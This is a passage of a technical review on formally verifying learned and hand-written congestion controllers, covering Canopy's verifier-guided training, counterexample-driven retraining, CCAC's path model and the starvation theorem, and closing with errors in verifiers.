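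The papers on whiRL, whiRL 2.0 and diffRL describe no attempt to reproduce a counterexample on an emulated link. Such a test would show whether a network can produce the measurements in the counterexample, and how much the controller's mistake lowers throughput or increases delay.

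## Can the certificate be made part of training?

When a verifier rejects a controller, engineers usually train another one, which may also fail. A counterexample identifies one input on which the controller goes wrong, but it doesn't measure how close the controller came to passing. If the verifier runs out of time or its bounds are too loose, the engineers don't even get a counterexample.

*Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems* (Tan, Zhu and Guo, 2021) shows how long this cycle can last. The researchers trained ten small models to predict where a database stores each record, and required every prediction to fall within 100 positions of the right place. Six models passed without retraining. Three passed after six rounds of retraining, once the researchers had loosened the limit to 150 positions. The last took 13 rounds, and the researchers had to loosen the limit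 again, even though all ten were linear models, which are far simpler than neural networks. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that retraining may never produce a model that passes.

Yang and colleagues designed Canopy to break this cycle by scoring the controller throughout training on how close it is to satisfying a property. The numbers below come from their December 2024 draft, not the final paper, *Canopy*, which appeared at the EuroSys 2026 conference.

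### From a verdict to a score

The simplest way to include a verifier in training would be to add a reward that is 1 when the verifier proves the property and 0 when it doesn't. But most controllers fail verification, so the reward would nearly always be 0 and wouldn't indicate which changes had helped.

Canopy replaces this verdict with a fraction. It keeps Orca's design, with a neural network of two hidden layers of 256 units each. At every training step, the program does the following:

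1. It takes the controller's current measurements and replaces only the recent queuing delays, once with the range in the rule about long queues and once with the range in the rule about short queues.
2. It cuts each range into five pieces and uses interval bound propagation to bound the new window for each piece.
3. It subtracts the previous window to get a range of window changes, and computes the fraction of that range that the rule allows.
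4. It combines these fractions into one verifier score between 0 and 1, in which the two rules count equally.

Suppose the previous window was 110 packets and the verifier computes that the new one lies between 76 and 115, so the change lies between −34 and +5. The rule about long queues allows only changes of zero or less, which make up 34/39 of this range, so the score is 0.87. If further training lowers the upper end to +2, the score rises to 0.94. An ordinary verifier would fail to prove the property in both cases.

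The training program then maximises

(1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × verifier score,

where the ordinary reward is Orca's and λ is a number from 0 to 1. With λ at 0, this is Orca's own training. Yang and colleagues chose 0.25. Neither reward can exceed 1, so at this setting a gain of 0.1 in the ordinary reward makes up for a loss of 0.3 in the verifier score.

Yang and colleagues started from the stricter problem of finding the controller with the highest ordinary reward among those that have a certificate. They replaced it with the weighted sum because the strict version is hard to solve. As a result, training can accept violations of the property if they raise the ordinary reward enough.

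### What the score rewards

Yang and colleagues describe the score as a distance, but it is zero for any range that lies wholly on the forbidden side. When the queue is long, a controller that would add between 1 and 5 packets scores the same as one that would add between 50 and 90. The score can also rise without any reduction in the worst violation. For example, widening the range from [−34, +5] to [−60, +5] raises the score from 0.87 to 0.92.

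Loose bounds also lower the score. The tiny controller from the earlier example satisfies the rule about long queues at every delay, but with a single piece its computed range is −0.6 to 0.175, which scores 0.77. The average score rises to 0.95 with two pieces and to 1 with four. Training therefore favours networks that are easy to bound as well as those that behave well. That is fine if the aim is a certificate, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

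The score also affects the network indirectly. In reinforcement learning, a reward normally depends on the state and the action taken. Canopy's verifier score depends on what the network would do across a range of delays, most of which haven't occurred in the current run. Because Canopy uses Orca's learning algorithm and treats the score as one more reward, it can't directly calculate which weights would raise the score.

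Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a more direct way to make the certificate part of training. The verifier's bounds are differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change in each weight would move them. It can then adjust the weights to tighten the bounds, as it does for any other training target.

### Certified shares and performance

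Yang and colleagues tested the controllers on their 22 traces. At every decision, they counted how many of the 50 pieces of each delay range the verifier could certify. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across hand-built and real traces and two buffer sizes, one and five times the bandwidth-delay product.

| Rule | What the share counts | Canopy | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long queues | Pieces certified | 54–69% | 24–44% |
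| Long queues | Decisions with all 50 pieces certified | 50–66% | Lower by a factor of 2.2 to 3.6 |
| Short queues | Pieces certified | 67–75% | 14–43% |
| Short queues | Decisions with all 50 pieces certified | 62–71% | Lower by a factor of 1.8 to 6.5 |

For each rule, Canopy's share of pieces that pass is close to its share of decisions that pass completely, which suggests that most decisions pass or fail as a whole. If 54 percent of pieces pass and 50 percent of decisions pass completely, then only about 8 percent of the pieces in the remaining decisions pass, so the failures cover most of the range of delays rather than a few at its edge.

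At any given decision, a controller that ignored queuing delay would change its window by the same amount whatever the delay, so it would always obey at least one of the two rules. Its certified shares for the two rules would add up to at least 100 percent. Canopy's add up to between 121 and 144 percent, but Orca's add up to 87 percent at most. Orca does respond to delay, so either it often responds in the wrong direction or its computed ranges are so wide that they include both increases and decreases. The draft doesn't separate these explanations, so part of Canopy's lead may reflect tighter bounds.

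Yang and colleagues trained a separate Canopy controller for the rule about noise. It had a full certificate for 44 to 70 percent of decisions, while Orca had one for fewer than 5 percent. They do not report a controller trained on both properties together.

The controller trained on the two queue rules also kept queues shorter in ordinary tests. Its 95th-percentile delay was 7 to 38 percent below Orca's with the smaller buffer and 29 to 78 percent below with the larger one. With the smaller buffer, it also used 0.1 percent more of the link than Orca on one kind of trace and 5 percent more on the other.

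Canopy's clearest loss came on the recordings from real networks with the larger buffer, where it used 7.5 percent less of the link than Orca. Capacity on these links varies a lot, and the rule about short queues applies only once the queue has nearly drained, so the controller may respond late when capacity suddenly rises. Canopy also used less of the link than Orca on Chen and colleagues' random traces.

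Against the hand-written algorithms, Canopy had much lower 95th-percentile delays than Cubic, and its utilisation was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than Vegas's. It had lower delays than BBR in most of the tests but used 2 to 8 percent less of the link.

A larger λ shifts the balance further towards short queues. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 cut delay by 32 percent and utilisation by 8.2 percent, and raising it to 0.75 cut them by 42 and 10.1 percent. With one piece instead of five, the bounds were so loose that the 95th-percentile delay was 1.88 times as high. Using ten pieces lowered delay by 27 percent but also lowered utilisation. Yang and colleagues chose λ = 0.25 and five pieces as the best combination, apparently using the same traces as in the final comparison, which may make Canopy's results look slightly better than they should. They also chose Orca's best saved version, which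 gives Orca some advantage too.

Canopy takes almost five times as long to train as Orca because it runs the verifier during training. The finished controller runs without the verifier.

### Orca's reward rose while its verifier score fell

Yang and colleagues also computed Orca's verifier score during training but did not use it to train the controller. Orca's ordinary reward rose while its verifier score fell, so the controller moved further from a certificate as it got better at the task. Canopy reached a higher verifier score with little loss of ordinary reward.

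This is the best evidence in the draft for putting the property into training. For Orca, more training on ordinary reward would probably have made the next proof harder, though an engineer might reasonably try it after a proof fails.

However, part of the fall may have a harmless cause. A network at the start of training probably responds little to delay, so it would satisfy at least one rule at each decision and score about 0.5 or more, like the imaginary controller that ignores delay. As the network learns to respond to delay, the computed ranges widen, and the score can fall even while the actual decisions improve. Running a tighter verifier on versions of Orca saved during training would show how much of the fall comes from worse decisions.

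The divergence may not be general either. Eliyahu and colleagues found that Aurora met the same two of its four requirements throughout training. In Zangooei and colleagues' tests, later versions of Pensieve broke the rule about rising throughput less often than early ones. Whether ordinary training helps or harms a property seems to depend on the controller, the reward and the property, so it has to be measured each time.

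### What exactly did Canopy certify?

In the draft's introduction, Yang and colleagues promise a controller and a proof that it satisfies its properties. They later acknowledge that training only encourages the controller to satisfy those properties and may not succeed. None of their controllers was certified for all inputs, or even for every decision on the test traces.

Even a full certificate for a decision varies only the queuing delay and holds the other measurements at their values at that moment of the run. Each certificate is a proof, but the share of decisions certified depends on which moments the traces produce, so it could be higher or lower on other traces. Most of the 22 traces are also hand-built, so the share isn't an estimate of how often the controller would obey the rules on real networks.

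Changing only the delay creates some combinations of measurements that no network would produce. Suppose the queue is empty when the controller makes a decision. To check the rule about long queues, the verifier sets the queuing delay high but leaves the smoothed round-trip time low. Handling this input badly lowers the controller's score, even though the controller would never receive it in practice. On a real link, a persistently long queue also raises the smoothed round-trip time and may cause losses. The certificates cover this realistic combination only at moments when a trace produced it.

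The shares also understate how often the controller obeys the rules, because interval bound propagation can fail to prove a true property. If 60 percent of pieces have certificates, the share that obeys the rules is between 60 and 100 percent. A search for counterexamples in the uncertified pieces would have narrowed this range, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

### Training on counterexamples

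An older approach turns the verifier's counterexamples into training data. Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, developed Tan and colleagues' early system into one that repeats four steps:

1. Train the network on the available data.
2. Test it on counterexamples from earlier rounds, and go back to training if it still fails them.
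3. Run the verifier, and stop if it proves the property.
4. Otherwise, collect several counterexamples, sample more inputs around them, and add all of these to the training data.

The quick test in step 2 avoids running the slow verifier on a network that is bound to fail. Together with the extra samples in step 4, it made the process 2.8 times faster on average than only adding the verifier's counterexamples after each round.

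Unlike Canopy, Ouroboros continues until it has a full proof or runs out of time. Wei and colleagues obtained verified networks for all five applications. The table compares ordinary and verified networks on four of them. The ordinary test uses data held back from training, and the other uses counterexamples the verifier found along the way.

| Network's task | Ordinary test: ordinary network | Ordinary test: verified network | Counterexamples: ordinary network | Counterexamples: verified network |
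|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how long a program will need a block of memory | 86.0% | 87.6% | 23.2% | 100% |
| Estimate how many rows a database query will return | 88.9% | 88.0% | 1.6% | 100% |
| Predict the response time of a storage drive | 96.1% | 97.7% | 1.9% | 100% |
| Tell whether an item belongs to a set | 99.9% | 99.5% | 4.7% | 78.6% |

The last network had to meet its requirement only with a stated probability, so its verified version still gets some counterexamples wrong. On ordinary data, the verified networks were about as accurate as the others, so an engineer who looked only at that test could not have told them apart. The ordinary networks' low scores on counterexamples don't show how often they would fail in use, though, because that test consists of inputs on which some earlier network had already failed.

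Wei and colleagues also compared their method with a penalty computed from the verifier's bounds, which is closer to what Canopy does. On the task of locating database records, adding counterexamples produced a verified network in four hours, while training with the penalty had not finished after 24 hours. This is only one comparison, on one task with a single input, and the developers of the winning method ran it. Wei and colleagues also required a full proof, and Canopy's results do not suggest that its score would have led to one.

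None of the five applications is a congestion controller. Wei and colleagues gave priority to systems that earlier verification papers hadn't covered, and one of those papers had already covered Aurora.

Congestion control is also harder to fit into this loop. When a network misplaces a database record, the program can look up the right position and add it to the training data. In congestion control, nobody knows the best window for an arbitrary set of measurements, and the rule about long queues only forbids increasing it. Ouroboros partly addresses this by penalising the output in proportion to how far it breaks the rule. But Yang and colleagues object that Ouroboros's way of choosing where to look for counterexamples works only in supervised learning, where the training data contain the right answers.

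Despite that objection, counterexamples can still be used in some reinforcement learning. *Trainify* describes a loop for controllers trained by reward. It divides the possible states into coarse cells, then trains and verifies the controller on those cells. If verification fails, the program uses the counterexamples to divide the cells more finely and trains again, until it has verified every property.

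Recent work on physical systems shows that such loops can succeed on small problems and fail on harder ones. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used one to obtain a proof that a controller with one hidden layer of 80 units stabilises the Lorenz system, a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour, within a stated region. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) applied a similar loop to a pole balanced on a cart and to a simplified drone. Its full method first estimates the region from which the controller can bring the system to rest. Without this stage, training on counterexamples produced nothing the verifier could prove.

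### Repairing only the part that fails

Retraining can change a controller's behaviour everywhere, as Chen and colleagues found with Orca. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that repairs controllers without retraining them. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and choose one action for each cell.

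A verifier computes, step by step, all the states the controller could reach. If some of them are unsafe, ReachECO looks for an action that would have avoided them. A car that is too close to an obstacle may be unable to stop, so ReachECO goes back one step at a time until it finds a point where a different action still helps. It then changes the action only in the relevant cells. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown".

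In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers it was applied to. When it was given a list of the states that lead to an unavoidable crash, it changed about 8 percent of a controller's decisions on average. Retraining the same controllers on the verifier's failures also led to certificates, but changed 97 percent of their decisions.

Another controller, which steers a simulated car, had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs. By the formula given earlier, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent. The verifier still found a possible violation after three steps, and ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the sampled runs missed a rare failure or the verifier included states the car could never reach.

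ReachECO can compute where the car might go because equations describe how it moves. A similar repair for a congestion controller would need equations for how queuing delay and loss respond to each new window, including the effects of all other senders sharing the link.

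## Does a proof about the controller carry over to the network?

A sender whose window never changes, such as the one-packet sender described earlier, satisfies both of Yang and colleagues' queue rules. On a 100 Mbps link with a 40-millisecond round trip, the bandwidth-delay product is 333 packets of 1,500 bytes, so a window fixed at 50 packets uses only 15 percent of the link's capacity. A fixed-window sender also satisfies the rule about noise, because its output doesn't depend on any measurement. In Canopy's training it would get the highest possible verifier score, and only the ordinary reward would penalize it.

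A window fixed at 1,000 packets passes the same checks. If the buffer is deep enough, 667 of those packets wait in it and add 80 milliseconds to every round trip.

### Would a stricter rule help?

The obvious fix is to require the controller to change its window. Suppose it must add at least one packet to the window whenever the measured queuing delay is below 10 milliseconds, and remove at least one whenever the delay is above that. A verifier can still check this one decision at a time, and a controller that keeps its window constant would fail.

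The simplest controller that obeys the rule always changes its window by exactly one packet. It does well when it is alone on a clean path. Its window climbs from 50 packets to about 417, at which point the link is full and 83 packets are waiting in the buffer.

If a Wi-Fi router on the same path starts holding every acknowledgement for 35 milliseconds, the sender measures a queuing delay of 35 milliseconds even when the queue is empty, because it has already seen a round trip of 40 milliseconds. Under the rule, it must then shrink its window at every decision until it reaches the minimum.

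The rule doesn't produce fairness either. If one sender has a window of 300 packets and a second has 50, both add packets at the same pace until the queue reaches the threshold, and then their windows rise and fall together, so the gap stays at 250 packets. They end up with about 333 and 83 packets, which gives the first sender four times the throughput of the second even though both follow the rule.

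One-step properties rule out particular bad decisions by the controller, but throughput, delay and fairness depend on how the network responds to the many decisions that are still allowed.

### What a closed-loop guarantee has to assume

A guarantee about throughput has to cover the closed loop, in which each change to the window alters the measurements used to choose the next one. The proof therefore needs a mathematical description of everything the path may do. whiRL's checks on sequences of decisions include little of such a description.

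Real network paths have features that textbook models leave out. Wi-Fi routers collect packets and send them in batches, which can delay some of them by tens of milliseconds. Receivers delay acknowledgements, and operating systems take a few milliseconds to run a waiting program. Other senders start and stop. Some networks limit a sender with a token bucket, which lets it save up unused capacity and use it in a burst.

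Nobody knows how likely each of these events is on a given path. *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a model without probabilities, which sets limits on what the path may do and allows any behaviour within them. Its tool, CCAC (the Congestion Control Anxiety Controller), searches for the permitted behaviour that is worst for the algorithm. If no permitted behaviour does serious harm, the algorithm is safe on every real path that stays within the limits.

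The model has a link rate *C*, a buffer, a fixed minimum round-trip time and a maximum jitter *D*, which is the longest delay the path may add for reasons other than congestion. Let *S*(*t*) be the number of bytes delivered by time *t*, and *W*(*t*) the capacity that has gone to waste by then. The central constraint is

*C* × (*t* − *D*) − *W*(*t* − *D*) ≤ *S*(*t*) ≤ *C* × *t* − *W*(*t*).

The right-hand side stops the path from delivering more than the link could have carried. The left-hand side lets the path fall behind that schedule by at most *D* seconds. The path may waste capacity only while the bottleneck's queue is empty. If *D* is 40 milliseconds on the example link, the path can hold back up to 333 packets and release them all at once. The model covers token buckets, batching and scheduling delays. If buffers are unlimited, it also covers any chain of such devices, with their jitters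 added together.

A user of CCAC writes the algorithm and a suspected failure, such as utilisation dropping below 50 percent, as logical formulas. The general-purpose solver Z3 then either finds a path behaviour that causes the failure or proves that none exists. The model has no fixed units of time or data, so one proof covers every link speed and every minimum round-trip time, provided the ratio of jitter to round-trip time stays the same.

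The solver can handle only about 20 time steps, with one to three steps per round trip. To prove anything about longer periods, Arun and colleagues use induction. They show that the algorithm always moves towards a certain set of states and never leaves it once inside.

### What CCAC found in hand-written algorithms

The oldest family of algorithms adds a packet to the window every round trip and halves the window after a loss. According to textbooks, the sender loses packets only when its window exceeds the bandwidth-delay product plus the buffer. With a 667-packet buffer, that limit is 1,000 packets on the example link. CCAC showed that with 40 milliseconds of jitter, losses can start at a window of about 667 packets.

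It also found a sequence that surprised its developers. In round numbers for the same link, it runs as follows:

1. The path adds 40 milliseconds of delay, so the window grows to 1,333 packets before one gets lost. The sender halves its window to 667.
2. The path delivers packets evenly until only 667 are in flight. It then goes silent for 40 milliseconds, loses 333 packets and delivers the other 333 in a burst.
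3. The sender counts these losses as part of the earlier event, so it doesn't halve its window again. Nothing is now in flight, so it sends 667 packets at once.
4. This burst overflows the buffer, and the sender halves its window to 333.

With the extra delay, a window of 333 packets carries only 50 Mbps. The pattern can repeat indefinitely, so the sender loses half its capacity even though the buffer is twice the bandwidth-delay product.

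BBR did worse, because its utilisation can be arbitrarily low. To look for spare capacity, it briefly raises its sending rate every eight round trips and measures whether packets arrive faster. CCAC found that a path can deliver these short bursts at the old rate, so BBR's estimate of capacity never rises. A cellular base station that is slow to give a sender more capacity behaves much like this. The proposed fix was to send at twice the calculated rate, a change Facebook had made independently in its own version of BBR.

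In 2021, Arun and colleagues could report only that the solver no longer found a failure in the modified BBR. *Verifying the Performance of Network Control Algorithms* (Arun, 2023) reports a proof that, in the model, the modified BBR always reaches full utilisation with bounded delay. A certificate for a single decision can't give that kind of guarantee, although the proof covers only one sender alone on a link.

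### How much freedom should the path have?

A path model can also be too permissive. If the link rate could change in any way at any moment, the path could starve every sender, and nobody could prove anything useful about any algorithm. The first versions of CCAC's model had subtler faults of this kind. One limited how much data the path could hold back but not for how long, so the path could hold a new sender's first few packets forever.

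Arun and colleagues excluded such behaviour from their model, along with some that does occur on the Internet. For example, a device that sends in bursts may sit in front of a very small buffer, which then drops packets whatever the sender does. They left this case out because no algorithm can handle it. A proof in the model therefore does not apply to such a path.

Other restrictions exclude failures that an algorithm could avoid. The model delivers packets in order and simplifies the algorithms' real code, so CCAC could not have found the BBR stall that Ahmed and colleagues traced to a kernel bug that appeared when packets arrived out of order. The analyses of BBR and Copa, another hand-written algorithm, also assume that the sender knows the path's true minimum round-trip time, the figure that misled the neural controllers in Mazilu and colleagues' tests.

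Like whiRL, CCAC can produce spurious counterexamples, which no real network could reproduce. It models time in coarse steps, and its developers made sure that the stepped model allows all the behavior of the continuous one, and a little more. A failure may depend on that extra behavior. No program can tell which failures are real, so a person has to look at each one and try to think of equipment that would cause it.

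To ignore brief jitter, Copa takes the lowest delay in the last round trip as its measure of the queue. Its designers reasoned that a sender using less than the link's capacity would see the queue empty at least once in that time. But researchers using CCAC found a path on which Copa's throughput fell almost to zero. When they restricted the model to a single jittery device, the failure disappeared and Copa always used at least half the link's capacity. The failure requires two devices in a row that empty their queues at different times, so that every packet waits at one or the other. This can happen on real paths, such as when a Wi-Fi device feeds another link. Two of CCAC's developers had designed Copa and had not thought of this case.

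Arun proposes two tests for a network model. At least one algorithm must be able to perform well in the model, and every failure the model produces must have a counterpart in a real network. A model that fails either test allows too wide a range of network behavior.

### Designing an algorithm together with its proof

A verifier can also help to design an algorithm. *Towards provably performant congestion control* (Agarwal, Arun and colleagues, 2024) does this with a tool called CCmatic. One program proposes candidate algorithms and CCAC searches for cases where they fail, until a candidate passes with a proof.

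A theorem about inputs makes the search feasible. Researchers have long disagreed about which measurements a sender should use. CCmatic's developers identified one set of signals and proved that if any algorithm achieves the desired performance in the model, then an algorithm that calculates its rate from these signals alone can achieve it too. A neural network could in principle take the same signals as inputs, though the theorem doesn't provide a way to train one.

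According to *"Solving" Congestion Control*, an essay by one of Copa's designers, CCmatic produced the first algorithm that limits losses to a constant number of packets per round trip on many real paths. It also led to proofs that an algorithm that tolerates more random loss must take longer to converge. Like the proof about BBR, this work covers a single sender. That case is common because traffic shapers and fair queuing often give a sender its own queue, but many senders still share one.

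### The starvation theorem

After proving that the modified BBR fills a link, the researchers expected to prove that two such senders share it fairly. CCAC showed instead that one sender could take nearly all the bandwidth. *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, 2022) proved that a whole class of algorithms has this problem.

An algorithm is delay-convergent if, when it runs alone on a path with constant capacity and no jitter, it eventually keeps the round-trip time within a narrow range. Let δ be the greatest width of this range over all link rates above some minimum. Vegas has a δ of zero because it settles at a fixed queue. Vivace's δ is about 5 percent of the minimum round-trip time, and BBR's in its basic mode is 25 percent. Every algorithm known to the researchers who defined this class that deliberately limits delay belongs to it.

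The theorem concerns two senders that run the same deterministic, delay-convergent algorithm. It assumes that the algorithm, when running alone, uses at least some fixed share of any link, which may be as little as 1 percent. If the jitter *D* exceeds 2δ, then for any ratio, such as a million to one, there is a network on which one sender gets at least that many times the other's throughput forever. Starvation here means that the ratio of their throughputs has no finite upper bound.

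For example, suppose Vegas tries to keep four of its own packets in the queue. Alone on a 96 Mbps link, it settles at a queuing delay of 0.5 milliseconds, and alone on a 960 Mbps link, at 0.05 milliseconds. Now suppose two Vegas senders share a 1,056 Mbps link, the first sending at 96 Mbps and the second at 960. Together they exactly fill the link, so the queuing delay stays constant, and it can be 0.05 milliseconds. If the path adds 0.45 milliseconds of jitter to the first sender's packets only, each sender measures the delay at which it would settle alone, so neither changes its rate.

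A much larger imbalance needs hardly any more jitter. At a ratio of 1,000 to one, the second sender would settle at 0.0005 milliseconds instead of 0.05, and the jitter would still be below half a millisecond.

The general proof follows the same steps. Link rates can grow without limit, but the delays at which the algorithm settles all lie between the minimum round trip and some upper bound. In a long enough series of link rates, each many times the one before, two must therefore lead to almost the same delay. Two senders then share a link whose capacity is the sum of those two rates, with jitter added so that each measures exactly the delays it would have measured alone. Because the algorithm is deterministic, each sender behaves as it would have alone, and one keeps sending many times faster than the other.

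Arun and colleagues then tried to cause starvation in running software. Each test put two senders on an emulated 120 Mbps link.

| Algorithm | Difference between the two senders | Slower sender | Faster sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copa | One sender received a single packet 1 millisecond faster than the true minimum of 60 | 8.8 Mbps | 95 Mbps |
| BBR | Minimum round trips of 40 and 80 milliseconds | 8.3 Mbps | 107 Mbps |
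| Vivace | One sender's acknowledgements arrived only at multiples of 60 milliseconds | 9.9 Mbps | 99.4 Mbps |

The researchers say noise in the emulator kept the ratios from going much above ten to one. These results can't confirm that the ratio has no limit, but they show that severe unfairness can occur without an unusual network, although the Vivace test needed rather large jitter.

*A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) identifies a further condition, also related to delay measurements, under which BBR starves.

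### Ways round the theorem

An algorithm may avoid starvation if it breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. Two senders that use the 50-packet window from the start of this section and have equal round trips get equal throughput, so neither starves. The theorem doesn't apply to them because they use a smaller and smaller share of the link as capacity grows. An algorithm designed for a known maximum link rate can also avoid starvation, but it adds a delay that depends on the jitter and on how much unfairness its designers accept. An algorithm could instead let the delay vary more widely, by at least half the expected jitter.

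Cubic and its predecessor Reno aren't delay-convergent, because they fill the buffer until packets are lost. In a simulation where one receiver acknowledged up to four packets at a time and the other acknowledged each packet, the faster sender got 2.7 times the throughput of the slower one with Reno and 3.2 times with Cubic. Arun and colleagues expect this unfairness to stay bounded, because the faster sender must eventually cut its window. They have proved this only for Reno's basic rule, over ten round trips and with one buffer size.

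*Congestion control algorithms are not fair* (Arun, 2022) suggested that someone might find an algorithm that limits delay without being delay-convergent. *FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) presented the first algorithm with a proof that unfairness stays bounded under jitter. Most algorithms use delay or loss to signal each sender's fair rate, which can vary enormously. FRCC uses delay to signal only the number of senders, and estimates the link's capacity separately. An error in the delay then affects only the estimated number of senders, which limits the damage.

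The FRCC paper lists Reno among the algorithms that starve, although the 2022 paper had reported only bounded unfairness for it. The two papers may cover different kinds of noise. Reno's throughput is proportional to 1/√(loss rate), so a sender with 100 times the random loss rate gets a tenth of the throughput, even if delay measurements are perfect.

In *Contracts*, Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2026) extend the argument to other ways of signalling a fair rate. They find that the way an algorithm signals this rate determines how robust it is to errors, how fairly it shares bandwidth, how much delay or loss it causes and what range of link speeds it supports. Improving one of these tends to worsen another.

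### What the theorem means for a learned controller

The proof does not depend on how the algorithm computes its rate. A neural network with fixed weights is a deterministic function of its measurements, so if it is delay-convergent and uses a fixed share of any link, it can starve a competitor. No verifier can certify such a controller as free of starvation in this model. Some learned controllers add randomness to their actions, but the researchers conjecture that the theorem holds for randomised algorithms too.

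Whether Orca, Aurora or Sage is delay-convergent would have to be established separately. Orca adjusts a window computed by Cubic, which is not delay-convergent, but Orca's reward favours low delay. The theorem would also not cover a controller that works only up to a certain link speed, though its unfairness could still be severe.

Arun and colleagues don't rule out that machine learning could find a better way to tell congestion from jitter. Learning wouldn't help within their model, because jitter there can look exactly like congestion. It might help on real paths, where jitter follows patterns that a neural network could learn. A certificate for such a controller would have to assume those patterns, and would no longer hold if they changed.

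The 2022 paper also shows that a delay-convergent algorithm must keep at least *D* seconds of queuing delay if it is to use a fixed share of the link on jittery paths. For example, raising the stricter rule's threshold from 10 to 50 milliseconds protects the sender from the 35-millisecond jitter, because an empty queue now always leads it to enlarge its window. But on a clean path, the same sender keeps 417 packets waiting for no benefit. It may therefore be impossible to certify a single controller for both short queues and high throughput.

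### Putting a neural network in the loop

The proofs for Copa and the modified BBR cover algorithms that can be written in a few formulas. Hè and colleagues called a proof about Sage's throughput intractable. They add that a verifier needs a model of packet-level behaviour, including the kernel's timing and changes in link capacity, and that operators of production systems rarely have one.

The neural network also makes verification harder, because the verifier needs a copy of it for every decision. With one decision at each of CCAC's 20 time steps, Aurora's 48 units become 960 and Canopy's 512 become 10,240. Eliyahu and colleagues' verifier timed out on one property with only nine copies of Aurora and almost no model of the path.

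Aurora and Orca are also awkward to model in CCAC because they multiply a rate or a window by a factor that depends on the neural network's output. Such a product is non-linear when the solver knows neither number in advance. CCAC stays fast by using only linear constraints, and in 2021 Z3 couldn't solve the non-linear ones needed for several senders. A lookup table can approximate the product, as CCAC does for a similar one in Copa, but it makes the model coarser.

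*"Solving" Congestion Control* answers the first of these objections, that nobody can model the kernel in detail. A permissive model only has to describe what the kernel or a base station could do, not predict what it will do, and a limit on jitter covers many causes at once. The essay makes this argument for congestion control in general, not for neural controllers, and it doesn't address the number of copies.

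Induction might reduce that number. CCAC's long-run proofs rest on short statements, such as that a window above a certain size will shrink within a few steps. A neural network verifier could try to prove such statements over one or a few decisions, and a path model could supply the rest of the argument. The stricter rule is a small example of this approach. For one sender with a suitable threshold and bounded jitter, it rules out getting stuck with an empty queue.

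It is hard to get a neural network to satisfy such a rule on every input. Whenever the queue was empty, the network would have to enlarge its window, whatever its other measurements were. Canopy often lacked a full certificate even for the weaker rule of not shrinking the window, and even with every measurement except delay held fixed.

*Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on queue length for the actions a system carries out after a filter has corrected them, whichever controller proposed them. The system divides a link's capacity among queues and can observe or bound the length of each one, whereas a congestion controller at the edge of the network has to infer the queue from delays that jitter can distort.

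## How far can the certificate itself be trusted?

Bilal and colleagues prove their theorems mathematically, but they acknowledge that no machine-checked proof covers the program that turns an operator's settings into constraints, the solver that corrects each action, or the software that forwards the packets. Their guarantee assumes that all three work correctly. Similarly, a certificate for a neural controller can be trusted only if someone wrote the right requirement, the verifier checked it correctly, the running code matches the model that was checked, and nobody has changed the weights since.

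### The requirement

Yang and colleagues chose the thresholds in their queue rules themselves, at 75 and 25 percent of the delay scale. Their rule about long queues reflects a preference for short delays more than a requirement for working properly. Cubic regularly breaks this rule because it keeps enlarging its window until the buffer overflows.

The rule can also hurt a sender that follows it. Suppose a Cubic sender already fills the 48 Mbps link from the earlier example, which now has a buffer of 400 packets. Cubic's window grows to 500 packets, the buffer overflows, and Cubic cuts the window by 30 percent to 350, which still leaves 250 packets waiting. With Cubic's usual constants, the window takes about seven seconds to grow back, and the buffer is more than three quarters full for about 87 percent of that time. If a full buffer counts as 100 percent, a new sender that follows the rule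 can enlarge its window only in the short period after each cut, even though it didn't cause the queue.

The heavy-loss requirement that Eliyahu and colleagues set for Aurora has a similar problem. A radio link that loses half its packets at random can produce the same measurements as an overflowing shallow buffer. On that link, slowing down reduces throughput without lowering the loss rate.

Nobody can look up the correct action in such cases, so an expert has to choose the measurement, the expected direction of the response and the tolerance. Zangooei and colleagues consider the directions well understood. That seems fair, but the tolerances are harder to justify.

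People also make errors when they translate a sensible rule into formulas. Eliyahu and colleagues explain their method with a toy network that has two inputs and makes three decisions, which gives six inputs in total. The text keeps every input between −1 and 1, but the printed formula lets input number *i* rise as high as *i*, so the sixth can reach 6. This error is harmless to a proof because it only adds cases to check. The formula also limits how far the second input may differ from the first, when it should limit how far each input moves between decisions. This error is more serious because it excludes legitimate starting points, where a verifier could then miss violations. Both errors are in an illustration and do not affect the Aurora results, but a verifier would have accepted the formula as written.

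Until recently, two verifiers could read the same file differently. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's original format for properties had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and these differed subtly in what they accepted. The 2026 version of the format has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

### Known errors in verifiers

A wrong proof is hard to notice if nobody can find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition. Marabou, the verifier behind whiRL, appeared to prove every property in a benchmark of image-recognition networks, and no other tool could refute any of them. The organisers later found that the result was unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou had called.

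Zhou and colleagues therefore built networks with known faults. For each fault, they picked a point near an ordinary input and trained the network to give a wrong answer there and right answers at other points nearby. The fault had to be hard to find, because many verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples and would otherwise never reach the proof stage. They kept the wrong answer's lead over the right one small, since a large lead made the fault easier to find. They also trained the network against the search's most recent attempts, then discarded every fault that a stronger search could find.

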